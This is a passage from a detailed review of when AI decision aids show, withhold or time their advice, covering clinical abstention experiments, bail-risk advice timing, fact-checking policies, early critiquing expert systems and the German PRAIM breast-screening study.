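Before seeing any gaps, everyone in the abstention group had to answer a question about what a gap meant. The required answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that participants should judge for themselves. One of the wrong answers was that the tool believed the condition was absent, so all participants understood, at least nominally, that a gap did not mean "no".

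A screen might show a score of 90 for heart failure, 15 for COPD, and the words "the model defers to you" next to pneumonia. A clinician could take the missing score as a sign that pneumonia is unlikely, just as most people would assume that a colleague who reviewed the same patient, said "heart failure, definitely" and never got to pneumonia didn't suspect it. Choosing the correct sentence out of three shows that a clinician understood the rule, but the clinician may still fall back on this habit a few cases later. Jabbour and colleagues also concede that they can't be certain participants fully understood.

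If clinicians do treat gaps as a "no", they should say "no" more often to everyone, whether or not the patient has the condition. The diagnoses fit this neatly, because missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false diagnoses fell by 7. A standard measure called d′ ("d-prime") makes the comparison more exact by separating how well people tell two groups apart from how readily they say "yes":

d′ = z(share diagnosed among patients with the condition) − z(share diagnosed among patients without it)

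Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. The rates in the table give a d′ of 0.86 without AI and 0.91 with predictions withheld. The clinicians could tell the patients apart about as well as they could without AI, but were less willing to say "yes".

A simple shift towards "no" would not produce the treatment figures. For treatment, d′ falls from 0.75 to 0.43 because clinicians missed more needed treatments without giving fewer unneeded ones. The margins of error are wide enough that this fall may mean little.

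Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Seeing scores for heart failure and COPD makes clinicians think of those conditions and give pneumonia less thought. Availability bias would also lead to more missed pneumonia, so the existing data can't show whether it or reading the missing score as a "no" is the cause. Withholding all three scores would separate the two explanations, because no score would be left on the screen to draw attention to another condition. The animal experiment comes closest to that test. Its deferral message did no harm, but the people and the task were very different.

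The other explanation is that the message makes a case seem harder and pushes clinicians into slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The evidence for this is thin. On a scale from 1 to 4, average difficulty ratings went from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with predictions withheld. The median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes in the abstention group and 19 in the other. Bondi and colleagues use nearly the same idea, that people think harder about a deferred case, to explain why accuracy went up, so it can explain either a rise or a fall in accuracy until somebody measures how hard people are thinking.

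The order of the cases is a more serious rival explanation. The three cases without AI always came first, so comparing "no AI" with "predictions withheld" also compares the start of the survey with the rest of it. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, as one would expect if busy clinicians became less thorough. But wrong predictions raised unneeded treatments well above the level in the abstention group, so they should have raised missed treatments above that level too, and they didn't. Tiredness could explain the rise in both groups only if wrong scores of "likely" misled clinicians badly and wrong scores of "unlikely" did not mislead them at all, which is possible but would be odd.

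Only the comparison between the two randomised groups is free of this problem. It shows that hiding wrong predictions prevents unneeded treatments but does little or nothing to prevent missed ones. Telling people that the model has abstained probably causes more missed treatments than having no AI, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies the order.

The result also may not fully carry over to a hospital. Clinicians judged written cases in an online survey, with no patient at risk, and each saw only three or four abstentions on average. The abstention rule was also unrealistically good because the researchers built it from the known answers, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. In the Serengeti system, which used a real confidence band, the model would have been right on 57.7% of the cases it handed over. A hospital's software would likewise withhold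 many correct predictions, so withholding them would help less than it did in this study. Clinicians might still misread abstentions just as much. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

### What the message should contain

Surprisingly little is known about how the wording of the message affects people, even though it is easy to change. Two experiments used similar phrases, "AI model deferred" and "the model defers to you", and got opposite results, but they also differed in many other ways, so the wording may not explain the results. Neither experiment compared two ways of telling people that the model had abstained.

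Wolczynski and colleagues used a third wording, "No advice available", in their experiment on personal finance. They told participants in advance that the system would give recommendations when it judged its input to be beneficial, an explanation they refined by testing drafts on 360 people. The software then withheld advice on two of the eight decisions, chosen at random, while a comparison group received advice on all eight. To see how the gaps affected the use of later advice, the researchers measured how often people accepted it on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people with a high opinion of their own financial skill, those who had sometimes gone without advice accepted 53.3% of it, compared with 38.2% for those who had received it every time. Among the other 340 people, the rates were 68.1% with gaps and 73.4% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

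The confident participants began to behave differently only after they had seen a case without advice, so the explanation alone was not responsible. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to relief from weighing up so much advice, but in their own analysis this relief accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. They warn that people may take unexplained silence as a sign of failure or incompetence. They also list alternatives that still need testing, including admitting uncertainty and giving no explanation.

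To stop clinicians from reading a missing prediction as a "no", a hospital could put the content of Jabbour's comprehension question into the message itself: "No prediction for pneumonia. This does not make pneumonia less likely." That would be an improvement if a missing prediction carried no information, but it usually carries some when the software withholds predictions because it is uncertain. The 58-year-old man with the faint shadow on his X-ray had a score of 55, in a setting where perhaps a few films in a hundred show a nodule. If the software hides that score because it is close to 50, the missing prediction means that his risk is well above average.

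Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, show how large this effect can be. They trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to hand over a tenth of all films, the methods handed over between 38% and 48% of the films with a collapsed lung. A film that was handed over was therefore four or five times as likely as the average film to show one, so a radiologist would be wrong to take the handover as reassurance.

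Telling the clinician "The model is unsure, and patients like this have the disease more often than most" gives her a vague prediction. Abstention was meant to keep doubtful predictions from her. The message could lead her to miss fewer cases but diagnose the disease in more patients who don't have it.

People also have expectations about the mix of cases, and these can mislead them even without a message. In a second experiment, Pesenti and colleagues gave 226 lay participants 150 pictures of galaxies that a deferral method had handed over, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. One group saw an even mix, and the others saw nine pictures of one kind for every one of the other. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half the pictures, but 62% when they made up nine in ten. Accuracy on the other kind also fell when it was in the majority.

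That is the reverse of the familiar finding that people miss rare things. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a fairly even mix and grew uneasy after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, the longer someone had been repeating an answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so the evidence for it is tentative. They suggest warning people that deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, but they haven't tested whether a warning helps.

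## Showing advice only where it is expected to help

A confidence band depends on how sure the model is, and learning to defer depends on whether the model or the professional is more likely to be right. Neither measures how advice changes the professional's decision. If the model scores a film at 97 and the radiologist has already seen the tumour, the score changes nothing. If she is undecided about the faint shadow, a 55 could push her either way. A trigger aimed at this change has to estimate, before the advice appears:

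effect of advice = her chance of being right with it − her chance of being right without it

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this effect depends partly on how much the AI's output adds to what the person already knows. Advice from an accurate model can therefore be useless if it adds nothing to that knowledge.

### A second model that times the advice

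Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment read a short description of a defendant, including his age, race, alleged offence and criminal record. They estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely he was to miss his trial or be arrested again before it. An algorithm trained on data from 47,141 released defendants estimated the same risk without using race or gender.

A second model then used the description and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth. If so, the participant saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Otherwise they went on to the next defendant. The second model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without help in an earlier experiment, plus simulated variations of those estimates. The algorithm had been closer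 than the person in a third of the original cases, so the researchers set the cutoff to show advice about a third of the time. That cutoff was a 42% predicted chance that the algorithm was closer.

The chance that the algorithm's estimate is closer to the truth than the participant's is only a stand-in for the effect of advice, because it ignores whether the participant will listen. The trigger is also likely to correct high estimates far more often than low ones. The truth is always 0% or 100%, so the higher of two estimates is closer for every defendant who violates his terms, and the lower is closer for everyone else. Suppose a well-calibrated algorithm gives a defendant a 40% risk. If the participant said 60%, the algorithm has a 60% chance of being closer, so advice appears. If the participant said 20%, that chance is only 40%, just under the cutoff, and no advice appears. Fewer than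 a third of these defendants violated their terms, so most estimated risks should be below 50%, as in this example.

### What the five conditions showed

Noti and Chen randomly assigned 1,096 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to five conditions. Each participant judged 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800 predictions. An estimate's error is its distance from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the error.

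| Condition | Predictions with advice | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Advice after every first estimate | 100% | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Advice at random times | 25% | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Advice timed by the second model | 37% | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Advice timed with knowledge of the outcome | 39% | 0.825 | 0.653 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 and 0.60. Timed advice beat constant advice on both measures, although it showed participants the algorithm's estimate in just over a third of cases. Randomly timed advice did not beat constant advice on either measure, so giving less advice was not enough. The second model's decision to advise or not was correct 74% of the time.

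However, the gain from better timing is small. Constant advice raised the quadratic score by 0.051 over no advice, and better timing added only 0.011 more. About a third of the defendants in the test violated their terms, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as the people with timed advice. The linear score is even less informative because it rewards low estimates. Answering "0%" every time would have scored about 0.67, higher than any of the five conditions, so the timed-advice group's higher score than the algorithm on that measure means little. The last row is a ceiling that no real system could reach, since advice to raise an estimate appeared there only if the defendant had violated his terms.

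The errors shifted as the tilt predicts. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk". Participants wrongly rated 38.0% of compliant defendants as high risk with constant advice, compared with 22.9% with timed advice. But the share of violators rated low risk rose from 41.8% to 51.4%. The false positive rate fell for both Black defendants (from 45.6% to 31.9%) and white defendants (from 29.7% to 13.2%), and errors were harsher on Black defendants in every condition. A court that adopted this trigger would probably detain fewer people needlessly and release more who go on to violate their terms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the court weighs the two errors.

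### The scarcity effect and imitation

Participants followed advice more often when they received it less frequently. When the algorithm's estimate differed from theirs, they adopted its exact estimate 73.5% of the time with timed advice, 68.3% with random timing and 30.5% with constant advice. Participants were randomised to these groups, but the frequency of advice wasn't the only difference. The timed messages told participants that their prediction was "likely to have high error" and advised them to improve it, while constant advice only displayed the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen acknowledge that their design can't separate these influences.

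Noti and Chen looked for a cleaner comparison within the random-timing group, where the amount of advice people received varied partly by chance. People who received less advice adopted it more often (a correlation of −0.23), which they call the scarcity effect. But the software never showed advice when a participant's estimate already matched the algorithm's, so people who thought like the algorithm received less of it. Those people may also have been more willing to adopt it, which would produce the same correlation even if scarcity had no effect. The personal finance experiment can't isolate scarcity either, because Wolczynski and colleagues told the group with occasional advice that any recommendation would be of high value, which gave people another reason to follow it.

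Following advice more isn't always better, because about a third of the timed advice appeared when the participant's own estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

Constant advice also changed how people judged new cases before they saw any advice on them. The algorithm never estimated a risk of 0%. Participants without advice estimated 0% 10.5% of the time and those with timed advice 11.0%, but those with constant advice did so only 2.2% of the time. In the groups that kept using it, 0% tended to be one of their more accurate answers, so people with constant advice seem to have learned to avoid an answer they had used well. Overall, first estimates were most similar to the algorithm's with constant advice and least similar with no advice. The groups were randomised, but the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and it is unknown how far a professional's judgment would drift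 over years.

### V(x), a curve for choosing the policy

Noti and Chen's trigger needs the person's answer first. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, last revised August 2026) consider systems that choose whether to show advice before the person has answered. Their method needs only one piece of information about people, the curve V(x), which gives the probability that a person decides a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI prediction of x.

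They applied it to fact-checking, where x is the probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides, it is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If a person decides after seeing x, the probability is V(x). The system should pick the larger. These are some of their estimates:

| AI's probability of "true" | AI right if it decides | Person right after seeing it, V(x) | Better choice |
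|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 65% | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The choice changes at about 33% and 69%. This gives a confidence band like Chow's, except that its edges depend on how well people perform when they see the prediction. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI here, because she could always copy it. V(x) falls below the AI's accuracy at both ends because people don't follow confident predictions enough.

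The same curve shows whether to reveal the prediction on the cases that people decide. In a batch where half the statements have a prediction of 50% and half 65%, people who see each prediction get 62% and 67% right, or 64.5% on average. People who know only that about 57% of the batch is true get about 64% right, so revealing the individual predictions gains half a point. In a batch that mixes statements at 24% and 81% so that 57% are true overall, people who see each prediction get about 76% right, compared with 64% for people who know only the average. Showing predictions therefore helps a lot when they span the whole range, but adds almost nothing in the uncertain middle, where the policy leaves the decision to people.

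Revealing predictions helps on average here because the curve is convex (it bends upwards like a bowl). The curve might not be convex if people made much less effort whenever the AI's prediction seemed certain. In that case, hiding some predictions could raise accuracy.

All this assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or the rule that produced it. To protect that assumption, Agarwal and colleagues always gave participants a number. When the system hid its individual predictions, it showed the batch average instead. A clinician who sees "the model defers to you" gets no number, and if she takes the missing prediction as a "no", V(x) can't predict what she will do.

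### Assistance that added almost nothing

Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve with 1,501 US adults recruited through Prolific in July 2024. Each participant judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, each shown with a calibrated prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could search the web and earned more money for accurate answers. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true.

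The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them on 2,000 new people. Each person judged eight statements under every policy, in random order.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people see only the average on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
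| People decide everything and see every prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see only the overall average | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements. Accuracy rose by more than a percentage point when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Also showing people the AI's predictions on the statements they decided added another 0.2 points, which could be chance. It also took more time, an average of about 20 seconds instead of 16 across all statements, partly because people decided more of them.

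That result applies only where the AI may decide cases alone. When a person had to make every decision, as UK rules require for X-ray reports, showing the predictions improved performance by about 3.5 points. Showing them as three broad levels worked as well as showing exact percentages.

The forecasts were good, although they underestimated the accuracy of people who saw only the overall average. For the policy with three levels, V(x) predicted accuracy of 73% on the lowest level and 79% on the highest, and the experiment found 73% and 78%. Learning to defer usually assumes that people perform as they do unaided, and that assumption would have given predictions of 61% and 74%. Statements on which the AI was confident were probably also a little easier for people.

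Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the person's own probability with the AI's could achieve 75.3%, less than half a percentage point above the best tested policy. Asking people first, as Noti and Chen do, would therefore add little when the AI can decide alone, but by the same calculation a better design could gain about two points when it can't.

The participants' main weakness was overconfidence. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they called certainly true and 29% of those they called certainly false. The researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how they weigh the AI's evidence would raise it by only 0.1.

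With a stronger AI, the best policy gives people an even smaller share of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the same statements. Using the curve from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would still give people 13.9% of cases, but would gain only 0.4 percentage points in accuracy. If people saw Sol's predictions and decided every case, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. The calculation assumes that people do as well on statements where Sol is unsure as they did on those where GPT-4o was unsure. This may overestimate human accuracy, since the statements where Sol is unsure are likely to be harder for everyone.

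### Fitting advice to the person

Both systems use the same policy for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether separate policies for, say, careful and careless participants would do better, and predicted gains of at most half a point.

Personalisation may help more when people's strengths differ by topic. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Modiste that starts with no information about a new user. It tries different kinds of support, checks whether each answer was right, and shifts towards whatever has helped that person on similar cases. In one test, 30 online participants identified animals in pictures with no support, a model's prediction or the consensus of other people. The researchers had blurred the pictures so that each kind of support was best for different animals, and the better of Modiste's two versions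 beat every fixed policy. In a second test, 50 people answered school and college questions with or without a language model's answer. Personalised support was no better than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better when they saw it. Modiste also requires immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, which is rarely possible in a court or a clinic.

Other research considers whether the person will follow the advice, an idea summed up in the title of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). Suppose a doctor's usual treatment works for 60% of patients. Treatment A works for 90%, but she accepts advice to use it only one time in five. Treatment B works for 80%, and she accepts advice to use B four times in five. Recommending A raises the success rate by 6 percentage points (0.2 × 30), while recommending B raises it by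 16 (0.8 × 20).

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the system stay silent and apply a fixed penalty to each piece of advice, so it advises only where the expected gain outweighs the penalty. They tested it with simulated players, not people, on Flappy Bird, a game of steering a bird past walls and collecting stars. A player that chased stars got advice mainly near walls, while one that avoided walls got it mainly near stars. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for disclosing information with human participants, with limits on how much it could show, and found that it helped more when participants followed the advice.

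Designing advice around compliance can lead to manipulation. If people underreact to a prediction of 80%, a designer might display 100% instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, with people making every decision, this kind of distortion would produce 74.7% accuracy if they kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned to discount the numbers, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for undistorted numbers. Noti and Chen avoided this problem by training the risk algorithm separately from the model that times its advice, so the timing model can withhold an estimate but can't distort it.

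### From online workers to professionals

Nearly all these results come from lay people doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments, and professionals may make different mistakes. In an earlier experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and gave their own evidence slightly too little weight. The online fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 80% of its proper weight and their own evidence 160%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. Radiologists would therefore have a different V(x), and cutoffs fitted to fact-checkers would be wrong for them.

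The algorithm's advantage may also disappear. Noti and Chen's algorithm was far more accurate than their unaided participants, so well-timed advice could help them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial that randomised whether a real judge received risk-assessment recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the risk score alone would have done worse than the judge. The trial covered only one judge and one tool, but *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, also concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Unlike an online worker, a judge may also follow a recommendation because ignoring it would look bad if the defendant reoffended.

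The form of the advice matters to professionals too. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time when the AI recommended a treatment, and 42.9% when it listed treatments to avoid. No form of advice produced decisions significantly different from those of unaided physicians. The results suggest that a hospital should test the exact screen it plans to use. They don't refute the assumption that only the probability matters, because the messages carried different information.

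### The data an organisation would need

A trigger like Noti and Chen's, as with the deferral methods, has to learn from past cases that record both the professional's unaided judgment and the true outcome. If software shows its score as soon as a film opens, nobody can collect the unaided judgment. The true outcome is often missing too, because courts learn whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if they release him, and hospitals seldom do a biopsy unless somebody was worried. A model trained on the cases with known outcomes may give poor advice on the others.

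V(x) is easier to estimate, because it needs only decisions made with a calibrated prediction on display and the true outcome of each case. A hospital that already shows every score may have thousands of these records. It would need about 1,000 cases near a given score to measure accuracy there to within 3 percentage points, and many more to study one doctor or a rare disease. Accuracy alone would also be the wrong target, because if 2% of films show a nodule, a radiologist who never reports one is right 98% of the time. The method allows other goals, so the hospital could measure a curve that treats a missed tumour as being as bad as, say, ten false alarms.

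Showing or hiding advice at random, as the trial with the judge did, would give the most direct evidence of its effect. A hospital could do this for a small share of films while its usual trigger handled the rest, then compare error rates with and without advice for each kind of case in that share. Continuing the test would also show when a new model or new staff had made the trigger obsolete.

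## Prompts that appear only on disagreement, from early expert systems to breast screening

With disagreement prompts, the professional must enter an answer before any advice can appear. This creates records of unaided judgment, which many other triggers must be trained on. Disagreement prompts date from the early 1980s, and radiologists in the German breast screening programme have since used a version of them on the mammograms of more than 250,000 women.

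### From first decision to record

The radiologist enters her own answer, and the software then compares it with a score she can't see. If she has entered "no abnormality" and the score is above the threshold, she gets a prompt and decides again. The software then stores the score, both of her answers, and the fact that it prompted her.

This design depends on the radiologist giving a considered first answer. If she is in a hurry, she could enter "no abnormality" on every film and wait to see which ones the software disputes, which would turn the prompt into an ordinary flag. Software can't easily prevent this, but it would show in the record, because her first answers would get worse over the months.

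The threshold determines how often the software interrupts. At a threshold of 50, the film of the man with the faint shadow, which scored 55, produces a prompt. A hospital that wants to interrupt on only one or two films in a hundred needs a much higher threshold, and his film would then probably not produce one. If she enters "no abnormality" and no prompt appears, she still learns that the model did not find the film highly suspicious.

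A designer could also prompt on the opposite disagreement, when a radiologist reports a nodule on a film that scored 3. The German software prompts only after a radiologist has called a mammogram normal, and other radiologists review the ones she calls suspicious anyway.

### Programs that criticised the doctor's plan

Most medical decision programs of the early 1980s took the facts of a case and recommended what to do. *ATTENDING* (Miller, 1983) describes a program that instead critiqued the plan an anaesthetist typed in for a patient about to have surgery. Miller thought doctors might accept a critique more readily than a recommendation, and that it might also avoid some legal problems.

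Criticising a plan required the program to do more than producing one would have. It couldn't know which approach the doctor would choose, so it had to be able to explore all the possible ones. It then had to weigh the risks of the doctor's approach against those of the alternatives, using rules of thumb, and explain the result in readable English. Miller's *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) reports that Yale was trying out the program to teach anaesthesia residents.

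Researchers came to call such programs critiquing systems, or critics. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defence research agency, defines them as programs that take both a description of the problem and the user's own solution. An ordinary expert system takes only the description, so its users must accept or reject an answer that they did not help work out and may not fully understand.

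Irandoust distinguishes two ways of checking the user's solution. A differential critic works out its own answer and compares the two, as the X-ray software does. An analytical critic looks for faults in the user's answer without solving the case itself. For example, a program with a list of ten dangerous drug combinations can catch them in a treatment plan it could not have written, so critics can be useful in fields where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge.

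An early experiment with working professionals took place in blood banking. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack donated red cells. This requires piecing together many clues, and a wrong answer can be dangerous. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave the same four cases to two groups of technologists. One group used a program that checked their reasoning for errors and commented as they worked, while the other had no decision support.

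The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005). The program's knowledge was incomplete for one of the four cases, and the group's improvement on that case was not statistically significant. Guerlain and colleagues still found that result encouraging, because people who use a program that does part of the reasoning for them often fail to recover when it makes a mistake. They argue that technologists who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's advice.

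One case is weak evidence for that. The experiment also compared technologists who used this critic with technologists who had no decision support, so it shows only that the critic was better than no support. Testing whether criticism works better than giving the answer at the start would need a third group.

These programs differ in how quickly they must respond. A technologist has time to reconsider a blood sample, but a doctor treating a bleeding patient in an emergency room doesn't. *Critiquing* (1996), a University of Pennsylvania thesis, describes TraumaTIQ, which checked a trauma doctor's plan during treatment and tried to step in before anyone carried out a faulty order. It could respond to possible errors using partial information. When the thesis compared the program with human judges, its evaluations of the plans significantly predicted their overall ratings of the cases. This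 shows that the program could recognise poor care, but not that it improved care. A language model in Kenyan clinics has since used the same approach, interrupting clinicians only when it detects a likely error.

### Two thresholds in a simulation

The German screening software combines the prompt, called the "safety net", with a second feature called "normal triage". Normal triage applies to exams below a lower threshold, and the safety net applies to exams above an upper threshold. Leibig and colleagues simulated this two-threshold arrangement, which they call "decision referral".

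They tested it on past exams from German screening sites. The table gives results from two sites whose exams were not used to train the model, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, weighted to match the mix in real screening.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | not applicable |
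| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Set to reduce false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two combined did better than either alone because the model made decisions only at the extremes, where it was very accurate. In the main setting, the researchers chose a lower threshold at which the model would still catch 97% of cancers. About 3 cancers in 100 would therefore fall below it and be classified as normal.

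Two features of the simulation make the result look better than it should, or at least limit what can be concluded from it. The first is that the simulated radiologist accepted every normal classification, even on a mammogram with a cancer, and every warning, even a false one. Leibig and colleagues say they did this to avoid guessing how people would react.

The second is that every cancer in the data had been found by screening, so at least one of the two radiologists who read each exam had caught it. The safety net could therefore catch only cancers that one reader missed and the other saw. The data could not show whether a prompt helps find cancers that both readers miss, which is what people running a screening programme would most like to know. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

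### PRAIM, the test in real screening

The German programme invites women aged 50 to 69 and, like the British one, uses double reading. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, where they decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the introduction of Vara's software at 12 sites. The study, PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. It was observational, so nobody assigned women or radiologists to use AI.

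The software scored every exam, but radiologists saw the results only if they opened the exam in Vara's viewer. For each exam, they could choose that viewer or their old one. An exam counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. That put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For 152,970 of the women in the AI group, one of the two readers worked without AI.

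The viewer had the same two features as the simulation. About 57% of exams carried a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their worklist before opening an exam. The safety net was a disagreement prompt. The radiologist read the exam first, and if she called it normal but the model's score was in roughly the top 1.5%, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked.

Radiologists could choose which viewer to use, and this left the AI group with more easy exams: 59.4% had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Some radiologists read all the exams tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer, where a separate tab lined them up for quick reading, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom that enlarges all four images together, and because its annotations did not display properly at consensus conferences if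 a colleague had used another system.

Eisemann and colleagues call the bias "severe", and it forced them to change their analysis. For each exam they estimated the probability, *e*, that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the model had tagged it as normal. They then weighted each exam as follows:

- AI group: weight = 1 − *e*
- control group: weight = *e*

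If radiologists used AI on 90% of exams of a certain kind, each AI exam of that kind gets a weight of 0.1 and each control exam a weight of 0.9. The kinds of exams that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI count most, and the weighted AI and control groups have the same mix of readers and tags.

| | AI, raw | Control, raw | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
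| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the study's headline result was one more cancer detected for every 1,000 women, a rise of 17.6% (with a margin of error from 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group, and a smaller share of its recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

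The radiologists who recall many women most likely also used the AI viewer more, in which case it is correct to remove the difference by adjustment. Among other checks of their method, the researchers repeated the analysis with a dummy intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%. The gain in detection is probably real, but the finding about recalls exists only after adjustment, so a reader who doubts the statistical model has little reason to believe it.

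More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. Adjusted DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. To learn whether the extra diagnoses help women, Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years and count the cancers that turn up between screening rounds.

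### What became of 3,959 alerts

PRAIM also recorded what happened at each stage after the model's score crossed the upper threshold.

| Stage | Exams | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| Prompt shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Prompt accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 | 38% |

The first drop is intended. The software showed no prompt on 1,726 exams because the radiologist had already found the images suspicious. An ordinary flag would have marked all 3,959 exams.

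Radiologists then rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 prompts, slightly more than half, whereas the simulation had assumed they would accept every one. Nobody knew at the time of the study whether the rejections were right, because a woman whose radiologist dismisses the prompt usually has no further tests. Any cancer would be found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. Eisemann and colleagues single out the rejected prompts as a group worth following, since radiologists could have been sensibly avoiding unnecessary tests or missing chances to detect cancer.

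When a radiologist accepted a prompt, the exam went to the consensus conference, where the other radiologists decided against recall in about half of cases. Of the 541 women who were recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The other 337 had further tests without being diagnosed with cancer, or 1.3 in every 1,000 women screened with AI.

One in eleven prompts led to a cancer diagnosis. The 110 radiologists in the AI group each saw prompts on about 20 exams on average over the 20 months, or roughly one a month, although some used the viewer far more than others. Alert fatigue seems unlikely at that rate.

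The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group, and 142 of them were invasive. They amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, so the prompts could account for most of the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues say that all 204 would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist may already have marked some of them. Two radiologists read every exam, and the study counts a prompt as accepted when the one who saw it changed her assessment.

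A fairer test of the prompt would compare the 3,959 exams with the 3,140 in the control group that the software scored above the same threshold without anyone seeing a warning. If prompts help radiologists find cancers that double reading misses, they should have found fewer cancers among the 3,140, after adjusting for who read the exams. The anonymised data are public, so someone could probably run this comparison.

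The figures also allow a rough check on whether radiologists read less carefully when they know a safety net exists. Among exams without the "normal" tag, and excluding the 204 cancers found after a prompt, the AI group found 13.7 cancers per 1,000 exams and the control group 12.5. Less careful first readings should have lowered the AI group's rate, so there is no sign of the problem here. This is weak evidence, because different radiologists contributed to the two groups, and most exams in the AI group also had a reader with no safety net.

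### The "normal" tag

Unlike the prompt, the tag appears before radiologists read the images, so it can influence their first decision. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams with the tag, 30 seconds on exams with no confident prediction and 99 seconds on safety-net exams.

Some of that gap would exist without any software, because exams that a model classifies as clearly normal are mostly easy for people too. The 99 seconds also include a second look by radiologists who received a prompt. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so the time saved by the tag itself is unknown.

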